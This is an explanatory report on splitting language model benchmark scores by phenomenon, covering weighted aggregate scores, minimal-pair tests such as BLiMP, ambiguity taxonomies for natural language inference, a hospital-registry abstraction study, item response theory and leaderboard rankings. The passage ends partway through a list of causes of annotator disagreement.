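# Breaking down language model test results by type of challenge

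## What it means to split a test set by phenomenon

Splitting a test set by phenomenon means sorting its questions by what makes them hard and scoring each group separately. A test set, or benchmark, is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and usually report one number, the share of questions that the model got right. But a benchmark normally mixes questions that are hard for different reasons. One may be hard because it contains a negation, and the next because a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Readers can't tell from a score of 87.5% which kind the model got wrong.

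Papers use these terms differently, so this report defines them as follows. An *item* is one test question or example, with its accepted answer or answers. The *aggregate score* is the single number for the whole benchmark. A *phenomenon* is a property of language that is supposed to make an item a distinct challenge, and a *category* is a set of items that someone has grouped together because they share that property. The two are easy to confuse, but items in a category may also share other properties, such as short sentences or rare words. A *tag* is the label a person or model uses to place an item in a category, and it can be wrong. The *taxonomy* is the full list of categories, with definitions and rules for assigning items. A *category breakdown* is a report of results for each category separately.

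"Phenomenon" also has a broader meaning in the literature. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses it for the ability that a whole benchmark should measure, such as multi-step mathematical reasoning. Sorting items calls for the narrower sense. The two senses are related when an ability has several parts, since those parts can be phenomena in the narrower sense. In the review, 61.2% of the benchmarks treat their target ability as a composite, and Bean and colleagues advise designers to measure the parts separately.

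### The aggregate score as a weighted sum

Suppose a benchmark has N items and each belongs to exactly one category. Category c contains N_c items, and the model answers k_c of them correctly. The aggregate score S is the total number of correct answers divided by N. Grouping the correct answers by category gives

S = Σ k_c / N = Σ (N_c / N) × (k_c / N_c) = Σ w_c × a_c

Here w_c is the category's weight, its share of all items, and a_c is the model's accuracy within the category. The weights add up to 1. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) uses the same expression for a model's mean performance across the subject areas of a benchmark. The expression holds only if the categories do not overlap. If some items carry two tags, each category still has an accuracy, but the weights add up to more than 1 and the sum no longer equals S.

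Even when nobody chooses the weights, they follow from how the items were collected, which is often a matter of convenience. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from readily accessible datasets, and another 27.0% took some of their items from such datasets.

A benchmark might have 950 common items and 50 that show some rare phenomenon. A model that gets 90% of the common items and 40% of the rare ones right would score 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 40 = 87.5% overall. If its developers improved it until it answered all 50 rare items correctly, the score would rise by 3 points to 90.5%. Raising accuracy on the common items from 90% to a little over 93% would add the same 3 points and leave the rare category as bad as it was. In general, raising a category's accuracy from a_c to 100% adds w_c × (1 − a_c) to the score, where w_c is the category's share of the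 items. For a small category, this gain is small however badly the model was doing.

### Ambiguity and natural language inference

Ambiguity is a good test case for this kind of sorting because sentences can be ambiguous for different reasons. A common test for it is *natural language inference* (NLI). The model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the pair as entailment (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be), contradiction, or neutral (the premise leaves the hypothesis open).

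The premise "John and Anna are married" is ambiguous. If it means they are married to each other, it contradicts the hypothesis "John and Anna are not a couple". If it means only that each has a spouse, the hypothesis could be true or false. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked nine crowdworkers to give this pair a single label. Five chose neutral and four chose contradiction. When the premise read "married to each other", all nine chose contradiction, and when it read "both married", seven chose neutral. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the ambiguous premise, not from careless workers. An answer key with one label would mark a defensible answer wrong, so AmbiEnt, the dataset containing this pair, accepts a set of labels.

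*A Taxonomy of Ambiguity Types for NLP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed eleven types of ambiguity so that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) could make "meaningful splits" in ambiguous data. "We finally reached the bank" is ambiguous because "bank" has more than one meaning, while "The girl hit the boy with the book" is ambiguous because the grammar allows either child to have the book. The paper separated these types because they may require different ways of working out what the speaker meant, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other. It left testing this hypothesis on models to later work.

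The John and Anna example also shows why a taxonomy needs rules for assigning sentences to types, as well as names for the types. Liu and colleagues filed the sentence under word meaning. The later taxonomy has a separate type for sentences that can describe people acting jointly or individually, such as "The students wrote a paper", and one could argue that the John and Anna sentence belongs there.

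### Minimal pairs

A *minimal pair* consists of two inputs that differ only in the phenomenon under test. The simplest examples come from grammar. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, compare "The author laughs" with "The author laugh". A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so it can be tested without being asked a question. It passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In such tests, the two sentences together make up one scored item. With NLI, each half can be a separate item. One could give a model the hypothesis about John and Anna twice, once after the ambiguous premise and once after the version with "to each other". A difference between its answers would come from the ambiguity or, less interestingly, from the three extra words.

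Words such as "ever" normally need a negation nearby, so Marvin and Linzen paired "No students have ever lived here" with the ungrammatical "Most students have ever lived here". A model that only counts short sequences of words got 6% of such pairs right, far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students". The two sentences differed in how familiar their opening words were as well as in grammar.

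### A short history of phenomenon-based tests

Machine translation researchers were already building test suites in the early 1990s, according to *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation* (2020). These suites are sets of sentences that each test one known difficulty. Researchers returned to them once neural networks had made translation so good that systems were hard to tell apart by general quality scores.

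For language models, the turning point came in 2018. The standard measure then was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts each next word in a text. Marvin and Linzen objected that most sentences are grammatically simple, so perplexity mainly reflects how well a model knows which words tend to occur together. They cited a comparison in which the model with slightly better perplexity made three times as many errors on hard cases of subject–verb agreement. Their alternative, *targeted syntactic evaluation*, used templates to generate about 350,000 sentence pairs covering agreement, reflexive pronouns and words like "ever". A standard neural network of the time chose the correct sentence in 94% of the simple agreement pairs. When a clause such as "that the parents love" stood between subject and verb, its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, while people scored 85%.

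*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to much more of English grammar, with 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs in 12 categories. GPT-2, the best model tested, scored 81.5% overall. It scored 99.6% on the agreement of reflexive pronouns ("Many girls insulted themselves", not "herself") and 70.6% on "island effects", which are limits on moving words to form a question ("Whose hat should Tonya wear?", not "Whose should Tonya wear hat?"). The overall score equals the weighted sum of the twelve category accuracies, where each category's weight is its share of the 67 sets. Reflexive agreement has two sets, a weight of 3%, and island effects have eight, a weight of 12%. These weights depend on how many templates the linguists wrote for each category, which may not match how often the phenomena occur in ordinary English.

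The 2020 machine translation suite was finer-grained. It tested 11 German-to-English systems on about 5,500 items covering 107 phenomena in 14 categories. One item is "Das Gericht gestern Abend war lecker". "Gericht" can mean a court or a dish, but "lecker" means delicious, so a translation about a court fails. Rules written for each phenomenon automatically marked most translations as pass or fail. A human annotator spent about 45 hours on the roughly one-tenth of cases that the rules could not decide. That figure excludes the time spent devising the items and rules.

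In 2022, Chen and Gao saved effort in *CURRICULUM* by converting existing datasets for 36 phenomena to NLI. By then, "phenomenon" covered much more than grammar, including puns, spatial reasoning and commonsense knowledge about social situations.

The models scored in these papers are long out of date, but the method is still in use. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) lists versions of BLiMP for Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch, Turkish, Irish and Italian, along with one that covers agreement in 101 languages. Its own Romanian version covers 50 phenomena. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, helped produce 6,000 of its pairs, and 5,942 of them passed a check by native speakers. In machine translation, the field's annual conference, WMT (2026), scheduled its test suite task for an eighth consecutive year, on the grounds that serious flaws can become "hidden in the average".

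### Three uses of a breakdown

The least demanding use is to describe a dataset. Researchers tag the items and count them, and no model has to answer them. The main requirement is that the tags are right. Li and colleagues planned to start by estimating how common each ambiguity type was in AmbiEnt, then add examples of the scarce ones. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) automates this process by taking its categories from concepts found in a model's internal workings and looking for those that a benchmark barely covers.

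Comparing models takes more, because each category also needs enough items for its accuracy to be meaningful, but it can reveal differences that totals hide. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) examined pairs of models whose totals were a median of 1.24 points apart and found that the median gap between their category profiles was 4.70 points by subject and 5.02 by skill. In *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, Manakhimova, Kunilovskaya and colleagues (2025) ranked ten translation systems with a suite of 465 items and found broad agreement with the official ranking, with some notable shifts. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, studied 1,000 models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They found that overall rank tracked accuracy outside science and mathematics more closely than accuracy within them. Somebody who picked the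 top 50 models by total score for work that needs heavy reasoning would miss roughly 22% of the right ones.

When models are compared on the same category, they all answer the same items, so any oddly worded questions are the same for every model. A comparison between categories is less reliable because the items differ. If a model scores 70% on pronouns and 90% on negation, the pronoun items may simply have been longer or had a worse answer key. The 2020 translation suite came with a warning about this problem, since its items were artificial and their number varied from one phenomenon to the next.

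Explaining errors needs the most evidence, because it means claiming that the phenomenon causes the model to fail on these items. A low category score could also have other causes. One of the networks that Marvin and Linzen tested scored 100% on simple agreement and 86% on simple reflexive pronouns. It was always right with "himself" and "themselves", but only 49% of the time with "herself", so much of its difficulty was with one word rather than with reflexives in general. This may be because "herself" is rarer in the training text, or because the network associated surgeons with men.

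High scores are also hard to interpret. Chen and Gao trained a model on the hypotheses without the premises, which should make NLI impossible. It still reached high accuracy on a third of their phenomena, as did the model that saw both sentences. A good score in those categories may show only that the answer can be predicted from the wording of the hypothesis.

Stronger evidence comes from changing one property and holding the rest fixed. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt all 67 BLiMP sets with common words and again with very rare ones, keeping each grammatical contrast the same. The rare-word versions include sentences like "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself". Across seven models, the overall score fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points between the common and the rarest words. The losses were largest where the contrast depends on knowing a particular word, such as whether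 a verb can take an object or whether a noun refers to a woman. Scores on agreement mostly held steady and sometimes improved. A model's errors on verbs and their objects are therefore partly errors about rare verbs, and the original category score could not separate these from the rest.

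## What a single score hides

Breaking down results by category takes extra work, so it is worth doing only if the scores differ enough between categories to change what someone would do with the model. The scores differed that much in a recent test on hospital records.

### One model, six kinds of question

American hospitals report heart procedures to national registries, which are used for research and reports on the quality of care. Trained staff called abstractors read each patient's medical record and answer hundreds of set questions about it, from date of birth to the reason for the visit. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, tested whether language models could do the same. Their main test covered 232 questions and the records of 25 patients. Some questions apply only to certain patients, which left 4,214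 observations, each consisting of one question about one patient. To make the answer key, two certified abstractors answered the questions independently. They agreed about 98% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

Before seeing any model output, the abstractors also sorted the questions into six categories by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning they involved. The timing matters because people who know which questions a model failed may be tempted to label those ambiguous. A second reviewer re-sorted a random tenth of the questions and agreed in 92% of cases. "Ambiguity" here includes questions on which trained people could reasonably give different answers, and facts that different documents record differently. For instance, an ambulance handover, a triage note and a nurse's intake form may list conflicting arrival times for the same patient.

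Overall accuracy was 89.6%. Averaging over the 232 questions instead, so that each counts once however many patients it applies to, gives 84.0%. The two figures differ because the easy questions apply to more patients and so have more weight in the first one. The categories differ much more:

| Category | What it asks for | Questions | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
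| Medication or event flag | Whether a drug was given or an event happened | 62 | 96.1% | 78%, 100% |
| Binary clinical presence | Whether the patient has a condition | 41 | 94.9% | 68%, 100% |
| Administrative | Details to copy, such as sex or a name | 18 | 93.7% | 48%, 100% |
| Laboratory or physiological value | A measurement | 10 | 90.1% | 72%, 100% |
| Clinical interpretation | A judgement based on several documents | 22 | 76.6% | 12%, 100% |
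| Event timing | The date and time of an event | 4 | 62.0% | 20%, 88% |

The 26 questions in the last two categories average 74%, and the other 131 average 95%. Since each question in the table has a similar number of patients, those 26 questions account for about half of all the errors but only a sixth of the output. Hospital staff with this breakdown could catch about half the errors by checking only those answers. With only the total, they would know that roughly one answer in ten is wrong but not which answers to check first.

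The models were little help in finding the errors. They were told to decline when unsure, but they declined only 1% of the time. They gave an arrival time for all 25 patients and got five right.

The table also omits the 75 questions with fewer than 20 observations. The 157 questions it includes average 91.5%, while all 232 average 84.0%, so the omitted 75 must average about 68%. That is worse than every category in the table except event timing. Questions that apply to few patients seem to be a separate weak spot, though some have so few observations that their individual scores are unreliable.

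### How firm the category differences are

The 62.0% score for event timing is the average of four questions, which scored 20%, 60%, 80% and 88%. Without the lowest-scoring question, about arrival time, the average would be 76%, almost the same as for clinical interpretation. Matheson and colleagues also found no significant difference between these two categories. Their data better support a simple split between four fairly easy categories and two hard ones than the pattern they describe, in which accuracy declines steadily as ambiguity increases.

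The categories also differed in ways other than ambiguity. The more complex questions went to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the simpler ones to Claude Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model. If "complex" roughly matched the hard categories, this probably made the gap look smaller than it would have been with either model alone. For most questions the model received a selection of relevant documents, but for three questions about dates and times it received the patient's entire record. Two of these, the arrival and discharge times, had the lowest scores in the timing category. Matheson and colleagues cite earlier research in which giving a model more of the record made its diagnoses worse, so the length of the input may partly explain the low timing scores.

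A more basic problem is that nobody recorded how often the two abstractors agreed within each category. If experts often disagree about arrival times, the answer key is debatable and a low score is weaker evidence about the model. Matheson and colleagues reply that the abstractors would then have disagreed far more than they did. But 2% of 4,214 is about 84 disagreements, and the arrival and discharge questions together have only 50 observations. The abstractors could have disagreed about all 50 and still have agreed 98% of the time overall. This extreme case probably didn't happen, but the overall agreement rate can't rule it out, just as overall accuracy can't reveal a weak category. The paper acknowledges that the many easy questions raise the 98% figure.

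Two of the four authors, Matheson and Castillo, work for Carta Healthcare, which ran the study, and the other two advise the company. Carta's abstractors wrote the answer key, and outsiders have to ask the authors for the question-level data.

None of this is likely to explain a 20-point gap between the easy and hard groups. Matheson and colleagues also cite earlier work with a similar pattern, in which models reading heart scan reports were nearly perfect on how well the heart pumps but much worse at naming the blocked vessel responsible. But it would be a mistake to quote 62% as the accuracy of language models on questions about timing.

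### Equal totals, different strengths

The registry study describes the strengths and weaknesses of one system. When someone is choosing between models, a total score can also hide which one is better for the job.

*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of tasks such as counting objects and following directions. Two of the models, both with about 70 billion parameters, got 3,743 and 3,736 of the 5,761 items right, but the first was better at judging the order of adjectives and the second at logical deduction about three objects. Luo and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it can't show how often models with similar scores have different strengths. The gaps that *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* found between near-tied models give a better idea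 of that.

In another pair of models, large differences on individual tasks nearly cancel out in the total. A variant of Phi-3-mini, a small model, got 3,253 items right, and the much larger DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B got 3,239. Phi scored 92.0% on adjective order, compared with DeepSeek's 56.0%, but 21.6% on recognising geometric shapes, compared with DeepSeek's 55.6%. Each task has 250 items, so Phi got 90 more right than DeepSeek on the first task and 85 fewer on the second.

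The two models had nearly the same score, but on 2,158 items, or 37% of the benchmark, exactly one of them was right. That figure would have been about 49% if their successes had been unrelated, and close to zero if they had succeeded on the same items. Their successes were therefore closer to unrelated than to identical.

### What a single ability would imply

*Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, makes it possible to say exactly what a total assumes. In its simplest form, each model has one ability, θ, and each item has one level of easiness, β. The probability p that the model answers the item correctly is given by

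ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ + β

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Suppose one model has an ability of 1 and another an ability of 2. On an item with easiness 0, their chances of being right are 73% and 88%. On a harder item, with easiness −2, their chances are 27% and 50%. The second model has the higher chance on both items, and would on any other item. A common extension multiplies the right-hand side by a positive number specific to each item, so that some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, but the order of the models stays the same.

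If a single ability level accurately described each model, nobody would need a breakdown to choose between them. The model with the higher ability would be the better choice in every category, and any swaps in ranking would be due to chance. But one model leads by 36 points over 250 items on one task and trails by almost as much on the next, and these gaps are far too big to be due to chance.

Luo and colleagues therefore added a term for how well each model suits each item. Their method places models and items on a two-dimensional map, and the closer a model is to an item, the more likely the model is to answer correctly. To test the map, they hid about a tenth of the results from 100 models and tried to predict them. Their baseline already let each model's strengths vary by task and by correct answer, but adding the map improved the predictions in all ten repetitions. So even a breakdown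 by task leaves out some regular differences between models.

Some of these differences have little to do with skill. One task, Web of Lies, has 122 items whose correct answer is "Yes" and 128 whose correct answer is "No". The model BgGPT got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. They scored 49% and 51% on the task, so they would look equally poor in a breakdown by task. Each model probably gave the same answer every time, although the data record only whether each answer was correct.

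Such habits can change rankings a lot. Luo and colleagues estimated how much doing better on items with particular correct answers contributed to each model's score. When they removed this contribution, DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th and Phi fell from 396th to 814th. But 97th is not necessarily DeepSeek's true rank. In a separate experiment with 17 models, a similar correction made the ranking agree less well with one based on the text of the answer options (the correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.88). The results do show that a category can have a low score because of the answer format, even when the category is named after a skill.

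### Choosing from a leaderboard

People often use a leaderboard to draw up a shortlist, but Paquin and Jain found that on MMLU this misses about 22% of the best models for STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The benchmark's designers classed only 3,153 of its 14,042 items as STEM, so the total score depends mostly on other subjects. Among 1,000 models with public parameters, the 50 with the highest totals included 46 of the top 50 on non-STEM items but only 39 of the top 50 on STEM items.

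That problem is real, but it is weak evidence that STEM is a separate ability. Any small part of a benchmark ranks models somewhat differently from the whole, partly by chance. When Paquin and Jain ranked models on random sets of items as large as the STEM set, 14.4% of the top 50 were displaced. When they drew whole subjects at random, the figure was 22.4%, as high as for STEM. Some of the displaced models probably missed the cut-off only narrowly. Near-identical copies of the same model differed by a median of three places in the STEM ranking, and in one case by 23.

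Paquin and Jain used item response theory for a more direct test. They gave each model two abilities, one for STEM items and one for the rest, and found a correlation of 0.965 between them. The version with two abilities also predicted held-out results better than the version with one, so the abilities are distinct but very closely related. For 83.5% of the models, the two were almost equal once put on the same scale. The largest differences in favour of STEM were among models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, which someone with a STEM task would least want to miss. The division is also crude, since it counts formal logic as non-STEM and memorisation-heavy college biology as STEM.

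Rankings can vary more when the categories are narrower. On the website LMArena, users type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the prompts behind 135,634 of these judgments, covering 53 models, into 53 mid-level categories. They compared the ranking in each category with the overall ranking, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two orders are identical. The correlation was above 0.93 for servers and storage, home maintenance and applied engineering, but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. Three of the eight Claude models were in the top five for that category, though none was in the overall top 20. A company using the overall ranking to choose a model for data processing would probably not have tried them.

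The overall ranking also depends on who uses the site. About 30% of the prompts concern programming and software development, a mix that suits a software company better than a school. The votes also measure preference rather than accuracy. On mathematical questions where one answer was right and the other wrong, users chose the right one 74% of the time. The model minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics by votes, but fourth in mathematics by accuracy.

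The models in these three analyses are old, but newer ones are also stronger in some areas than others. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led 167 to 164, so a programmer who chose by the overall index would have picked the model with the lower programming score.

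Sometimes which model ranks higher depends on a single component of the score. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) combines several benchmarks of how AI systems affect their users. The model Terra scored slightly higher than the model Luna on the measures of positive effects, but leaving out either of two benchmarks put Luna ahead. GLM-5.2 was near the bottom of the same overall comparison but had the best results on support for creativity.

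### How many benchmarks measure several things at once

These examples matter because most benchmarks aim to measure a combination of abilities. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts read the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Of these benchmarks, 61.2% treat what they measure as a composite, and 36.5% treat it as a single whole. "Agentic capability", for example, may include recognising what the user wants and producing output in a fixed format. The percentages are approximate because classifying a benchmark takes judgement. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement across all the questions averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

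Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to show what measuring the parts separately would involve. GSM8K was designed to test reasoning, but a model also has to understand the text of each problem and do the arithmetic, and a wrong answer could come from a failure at any of the three. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each problem by how much reading and how much logical reasoning it needs, which allows scores to be broken down by category. They also suggest having the model give its answer as an expression for a computer to evaluate, so that arithmetic slips don't count. This change of format removes an unwanted difficulty from every problem, and is the better solution when nobody is interested in measuring the extra skill.

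Designers also need to know whether a difference between two scores is more than noise, but the review found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Splitting the items into categories makes real differences harder to tell from noise, because each category has fewer items.

### When a total is enough

A total is enough to choose between two models if one of them leads in every category. Suppose the models have accuracies a_c and b_c in category c, which has weight w_c. The difference between their totals is

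Σ w_c × (a_c − b_c)

If every a_c is larger than the matching b_c, no term can be negative, so the first model has the higher total whatever the weights are. This holds as long as both totals use the same weights, as they do when both models answer the same items.

When two models each lead in some categories, the weights of those categories determine which model has the higher total. On adjective order Phi was 36 points ahead of DeepSeek, and on geometric shapes it was 34 points behind. In a benchmark with only these two tasks, Phi would have the higher total if adjective order made up more than 34/70, or about 49%, of the items. With equal weights it would win by one point, and a small change in the mix of items would reverse the result. Somebody who needs a model to recognise shapes should ignore that total. Even a clearly better model may lose a few small categories by chance, so most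 users don't need a model that leads in every category.

A total also works if the benchmark has the same mix of items as the user's own work. A hospital with patients and questions like those in the registry study could use the 89.6% to estimate how many answers its staff would have to correct, though it would need the breakdown to decide which ones to check. Totals are also useful for following progress over several years, and *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* calls them "vital" for this purpose. Bean and colleagues mention one more case, in which several tests measure the same thing and none is adequate alone. Combining them makes sense then because nobody needs the separate results.

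Neither a total score nor a breakdown can reveal weaknesses on work that the benchmark leaves out. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index.

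## Choosing the categories: the case of ambiguity types

Researchers have published at least ten lists of ambiguity types since 2022, and they disagree even on basic matters, such as whether vagueness is a kind of ambiguity. Much of the disagreement comes from their having different data and tasks in mind.

### What AmbiEnt contains

AmbiEnt, the dataset that Li and colleagues planned to sort, has 1,645 NLI items, of which 35.2% (about 580) are ambiguous. An unambiguous item has one accepted label, and an ambiguous item has two or three, each with a rewrite that makes the matching reading explicit. Liu and colleagues treat a sentence as ambiguous only if its readings lead to different labels, so "We finally reached the bank" would be an unambiguous premise for the hypothesis "We arrived somewhere". They did not try to list every possible meaning of a sentence, and they cite an earlier count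 in which one sentence in twenty had at least 650,000 possible analyses when each ordering of words like "every" and "many" was counted separately.

Liu and colleagues wrote or picked 142 of the items, using linguistics textbooks and older NLI datasets. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote the other 1,503. For each prompt, the researchers took an existing item on which two annotators had disagreed, added the four most similar items, and asked the model for more pairs of the same kind. They hoped the five items would share a pattern. In one group, sentences about the past implied something about the present. For example, "When I was young, I was obsessed with the supernatural" suggests that the speaker no longer is.

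InstructGPT generated 104,071 pairs, of which 77,564 remained after copies and repetitive pairs were removed. Further filtering kept only pairs whose label a smaller NLI model predicted with at least slight uncertainty, and after some balancing 16,826 remained. Because experts work slowly, only 2,616 of these went to human annotators, who were 37 linguistics students. Two students worked independently on each pair, either choosing labels and writing rewrites or discarding the pair. Members of the research team then merged the two versions, leaving 1,503 pairs.

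The team also narrowed what counts as ambiguity at this stage. They excluded vague pairs, such as "He is six feet tall" followed by "He is tall", and pairs whose label depended only on the order of events. A list of types based on AmbiEnt will therefore leave out such cases, even if they are common elsewhere.

To see what kinds of ambiguity they had collected, two of the researchers sorted 100 random ambiguous items into seven types:

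| Type | Share | Example | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 44.8% | "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" | The speaker is worried about it, or is breaking the news |
| Lexical | 20.0% | "John and Anna are married" | To each other, or each to somebody |
| Syntactic | 8.6% | "There will be more interesting seminars" | A larger number of seminars, or better ones |
| Scopal | 7.6% | "The novel has not been banned in many schools" | Many schools allow it, or not many have banned it |
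| Coreference | 2.9% | "next December", said in March | This year's December, or next year's |
| Figurative | 1.9% | "It is difficult to believe" that the author was 23 | It is astonishing, or it is doubtful |
| Other | 14.3% | "half of all Americans" | Exactly half, or about half |

Each ambiguity received one tag, so an item with two ambiguities could have two tags. The percentages are therefore shares of ambiguities, not of items. They are consistent with a total of 105 tags, of which 47 were pragmatic and two figurative, so the smallest percentages rest on very few cases. Liu and colleagues warn that the mix of ambiguity types may not match that of ordinary language.

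When an ambiguity fit two types, the researchers chose whichever came first in a fixed order: lexical, syntactic, figurative, pragmatic, scopal, coreference. A case that was both pragmatic and scopal counted as pragmatic. A different order could have changed the share of sentences assigned to each type.

### The eleven types

Three of the four people who wrote the 2024 taxonomy had also worked on AmbiEnt, and they presented the new list as a refinement of the old one. Four types carry over with little change. *Lexical* ambiguity is about word meaning. In "The speaker is at the front of the room", the speaker may be a person or a loudspeaker. *Syntactic* ambiguity is about grammatical structure. A "superfluous hair remover" either removes superfluous hair or is itself superfluous. *Scopal* ambiguity is about which of two expressions applies first. "Every student read two poems" can mean that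 each student read two poems, possibly different ones, or that every student read the same two. *Coreferential* ambiguity is about what a pronoun refers to. In "Abby told Brittney that she upset Courtney", "she" could be Abby or Brittney.

The figurative type becomes *idiomatic*, for phrases that also have a literal meaning. For example, "She didn't see the big picture" can mean that she missed the point or that she didn't see a large painting.

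Li and colleagues use two narrower types in place of the large pragmatic one. *Implicative* ambiguity concerns what a speaker suggests without saying it. "Some gems in this box are fake" usually suggests that others are real. But a speaker who has checked only a few gems, and found them all fake, may mean that perhaps every gem in the box is. *Presuppositional* ambiguity concerns what a speaker takes for granted. Someone who says "Jane left early too" may be assuming that somebody else left early, or that Jane did something else, such as arriving early.

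The remaining four types had no separate place in the 2023 list:

- *Elliptical*: in "Peter walked his dog, and Dan did, too", the missing words leave open whose dog Dan walked.
- *Collective/distributive*: "Jenny and Zoe solved the puzzle" may describe one joint solution or two separate ones.
- *Generic/non-generic*: "Dinosaurs ate kelp" may be about their usual diet or a particular meal.
- *Type/token*: "I paid for the same car" may mean that the speaker bought the same model as the listener, or paid twice for one car.

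The new list is easier to apply to many sentences, because the 2023 definition of pragmatic ambiguity, "literal and pragmatic interpretations are present", could describe a great deal. But some of the new categories are hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues classify "You should visit Norway in the summer" as a type/token case, since it may refer to the coming summer or to the season, and "John ate breakfast with a gold fork" as a generic case, since it may describe one breakfast or a habit. Both sentences leave open whether the speaker means one occasion or occasions in general, so an annotator could reasonably put them in the same category.

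The list also has no "other" type. "Half of all Americans" can mean exactly half or about half, and none of the eleven definitions fits this ambiguity well. Unless annotators may leave an item untagged, they will have to assign such cases a type that doesn't fit.

Li and colleagues planned to count the types in AmbiEnt, add examples of the scarce ones, and design special tasks for the types that proved hardest for models. They called the paper a "work-in-progress", and no version of AmbiEnt labelled with all eleven types appears to have followed. Liu and colleagues released the data and annotations in a public repository, whose description does not mention type labels.

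A year later, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, still described the lack of NLI data annotated by ambiguity type as a main obstacle. They merged three earlier taxonomies, including the one with eleven types, into four broad groups: lexical, syntactic, semantic and pragmatic. This was a position paper, so they did not test whether annotators could use the four groups.

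Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) came closest to the planned annotation in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*. They needed examples of each type to look for representations of ambiguity inside language models, so they paired AmbiEnt's ambiguous sentences with their rewrites and sorted the pairs into 621 pragmatic, 305 lexical, 112 scopal and 95 syntactic. They dropped the other types, which had too few pairs. They credit Li and colleagues for the labels, but "pragmatic" comes from the 2023 list. Elsewhere they call "Maria spilled the beans" idiomatic, a label from the 2024 list.

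Whatever their source, the labels support part of the 2023 estimate. Among these four types, 55% of the pairs are pragmatic and 27% lexical, compared with 55% and 25% of the tags in the original sample. The "other" tags are harder to explain. The sample had nearly twice as many of them as scopal tags, yet every category that Nikas and colleagues dropped was smaller than the syntactic one. Someone must have found types for many of the "other" cases or divided them among several small categories.

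### Types for other tasks

A list made for a different task can have very different categories. In *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata (2024) studied questions that a model has to translate into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They call a question ambiguous if it corresponds to at least two queries that return different results from the database at hand. "What activities does each gym offer?" may ask for each gym's own list or for the activities that all the gyms have in common, which they call *scope* ambiguity. In *attachment* ambiguity, it is unclear what a phrase describes. In a request for "writers and editors who have work-for-hire contracts", the contracts may apply only to the editors or to the writers as well. Their third type is *vagueness*, as when "banking institution" could refer to a bank, a branch or both. They acknowledge that vagueness and ambiguity are often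 considered distinct but combine them for simplicity. They leave out lexical ambiguity, the second-largest type in AmbiEnt, because it is less common in database questions.

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) is about when a chatbot should ask the user a clarifying question. Its benchmark has about 12,000 queries in eight categories, which fall into three groups. One group covers queries that don't match the model's knowledge, because they mention something *unfamiliar* to it, such as a "Samsung Chromecast", or contain a *contradiction*. Another covers language, with a *lexical* category ("the source of Nile" could be a place or a board game) and a *semantic* one ("When did he land on the moon?"). The last covers missing details, sorted by *whom*, *when*, *where* and *what*. For example, someone who asks how to reach New York has not said where they are starting from.

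Two of these categories have misleading names. "Semantic" sounds broad and is defined to cover any sentence that has several readings for lack of context, but all its items are about unclear pronouns. "What" covers any missing detail that doesn't fit the other categories. It is the largest of the eight categories, with 1,255 of the 5,782 ambiguous queries, and its score is the hardest to interpret. Zhang and colleagues also omit pragmatic and syntactic ambiguity because they consider them uncommon in information retrieval, but those two types made up over half the tags in the AmbiEnt sample.

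A further list came out of research on why people disagree about NLI labels. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, studied 510 items with uncertain labels, 450 of which had 100 judgments each. They attributed some of the disagreement to unclear instructions or to annotators' habits, and the rest to the sentences themselves. For the sentences they distinguished five causes:

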